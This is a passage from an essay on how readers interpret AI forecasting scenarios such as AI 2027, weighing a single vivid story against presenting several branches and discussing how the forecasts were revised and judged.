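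This error makes a confident forecast sound weaker, so it can't explain why people generally read scenarios as predictions, but it does matter for extreme branches. If a modeller calls 700 GW of AI training "very unlikely", meaning a chance of less than 10%, many readers will imagine a considerably higher chance. A utility might then plan for a branch that the modeller included only as a test.

No published experiment appears to have tested how people read AI scenarios, so the evidence here comes from research on elections, diplomacy, weather and climate. Researchers could run a direct test at little cost by showing one group Dean's path as a single bold line and another group the same path among several branches, then asking both groups how likely it is that there will be 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about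 100 readers per group would give the usual 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 10 points.

### The case for a single vivid scenario

Lifland told AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that vague statements are more likely to be right, but that working through specific possibilities is valuable even when each is unlikely. Critics can then dispute a particular step, such as who buys the chips or when they arrive.

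The AI 2027 team invited criticism. It had hundreds of people review drafts, ran its role-playing exercise more than 30 times, and offered $100 for each error and at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast. There is some evidence that publication exposed mistakes. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the team's timelines model.

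However, those corrections were to the model, which the team had published alongside the story. The assumptions that made Dean's chip production forecast too low are likewise in his tables, where a reader could find them without knowing the plot. The story probably contributed most by bringing readers to the tables. Few people would otherwise have read a forecast of high-bandwidth memory production, let alone checked it.

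The second argument, that vivid scenarios get read, is clearly true of AI 2027. It's harder to say how much readers learned, since the newspapers that covered the scenario heavily also confused its mode with its median. Attention seems more useful when it leads to a specific disagreement than when readers remember only a year.

Supporters can also point to Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", from 2021. Astral Codex Ten describes it as strikingly accurate, while noting that the US restricted chip exports in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as the scenario predicted, and that a predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen. This is evidence that Kokotajlo forecasts well, but it is weaker evidence for the scenario format, because people remember a scenario that came true and forget the ones that didn't. The blog's author, who helped write AI 2027, doesn't expect to be as lucky again.

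Authors can themselves treat a scenario as a prediction when events match it. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten wrote that AI 2027 had "predicted" the rapid rise of coding agents early that year. At launch, the same blog had presented it as a fast scenario at the 80th percentile, which means events should fall behind it about four times in five. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that events were moving somewhat more slowly than the scenario. If the authors count the coding agents as a success, they also have to count the parts that arrive late.

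A single story is easier to defend when it is presented alongside alternatives. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for good alternative scenarios, and its site links to a different branch by someone who gave feedback. But an alternative must be just as readable to have any effect. If one branch gets a story and a bold line while the others get a row in a table, most readers will remember only the branch with the story.
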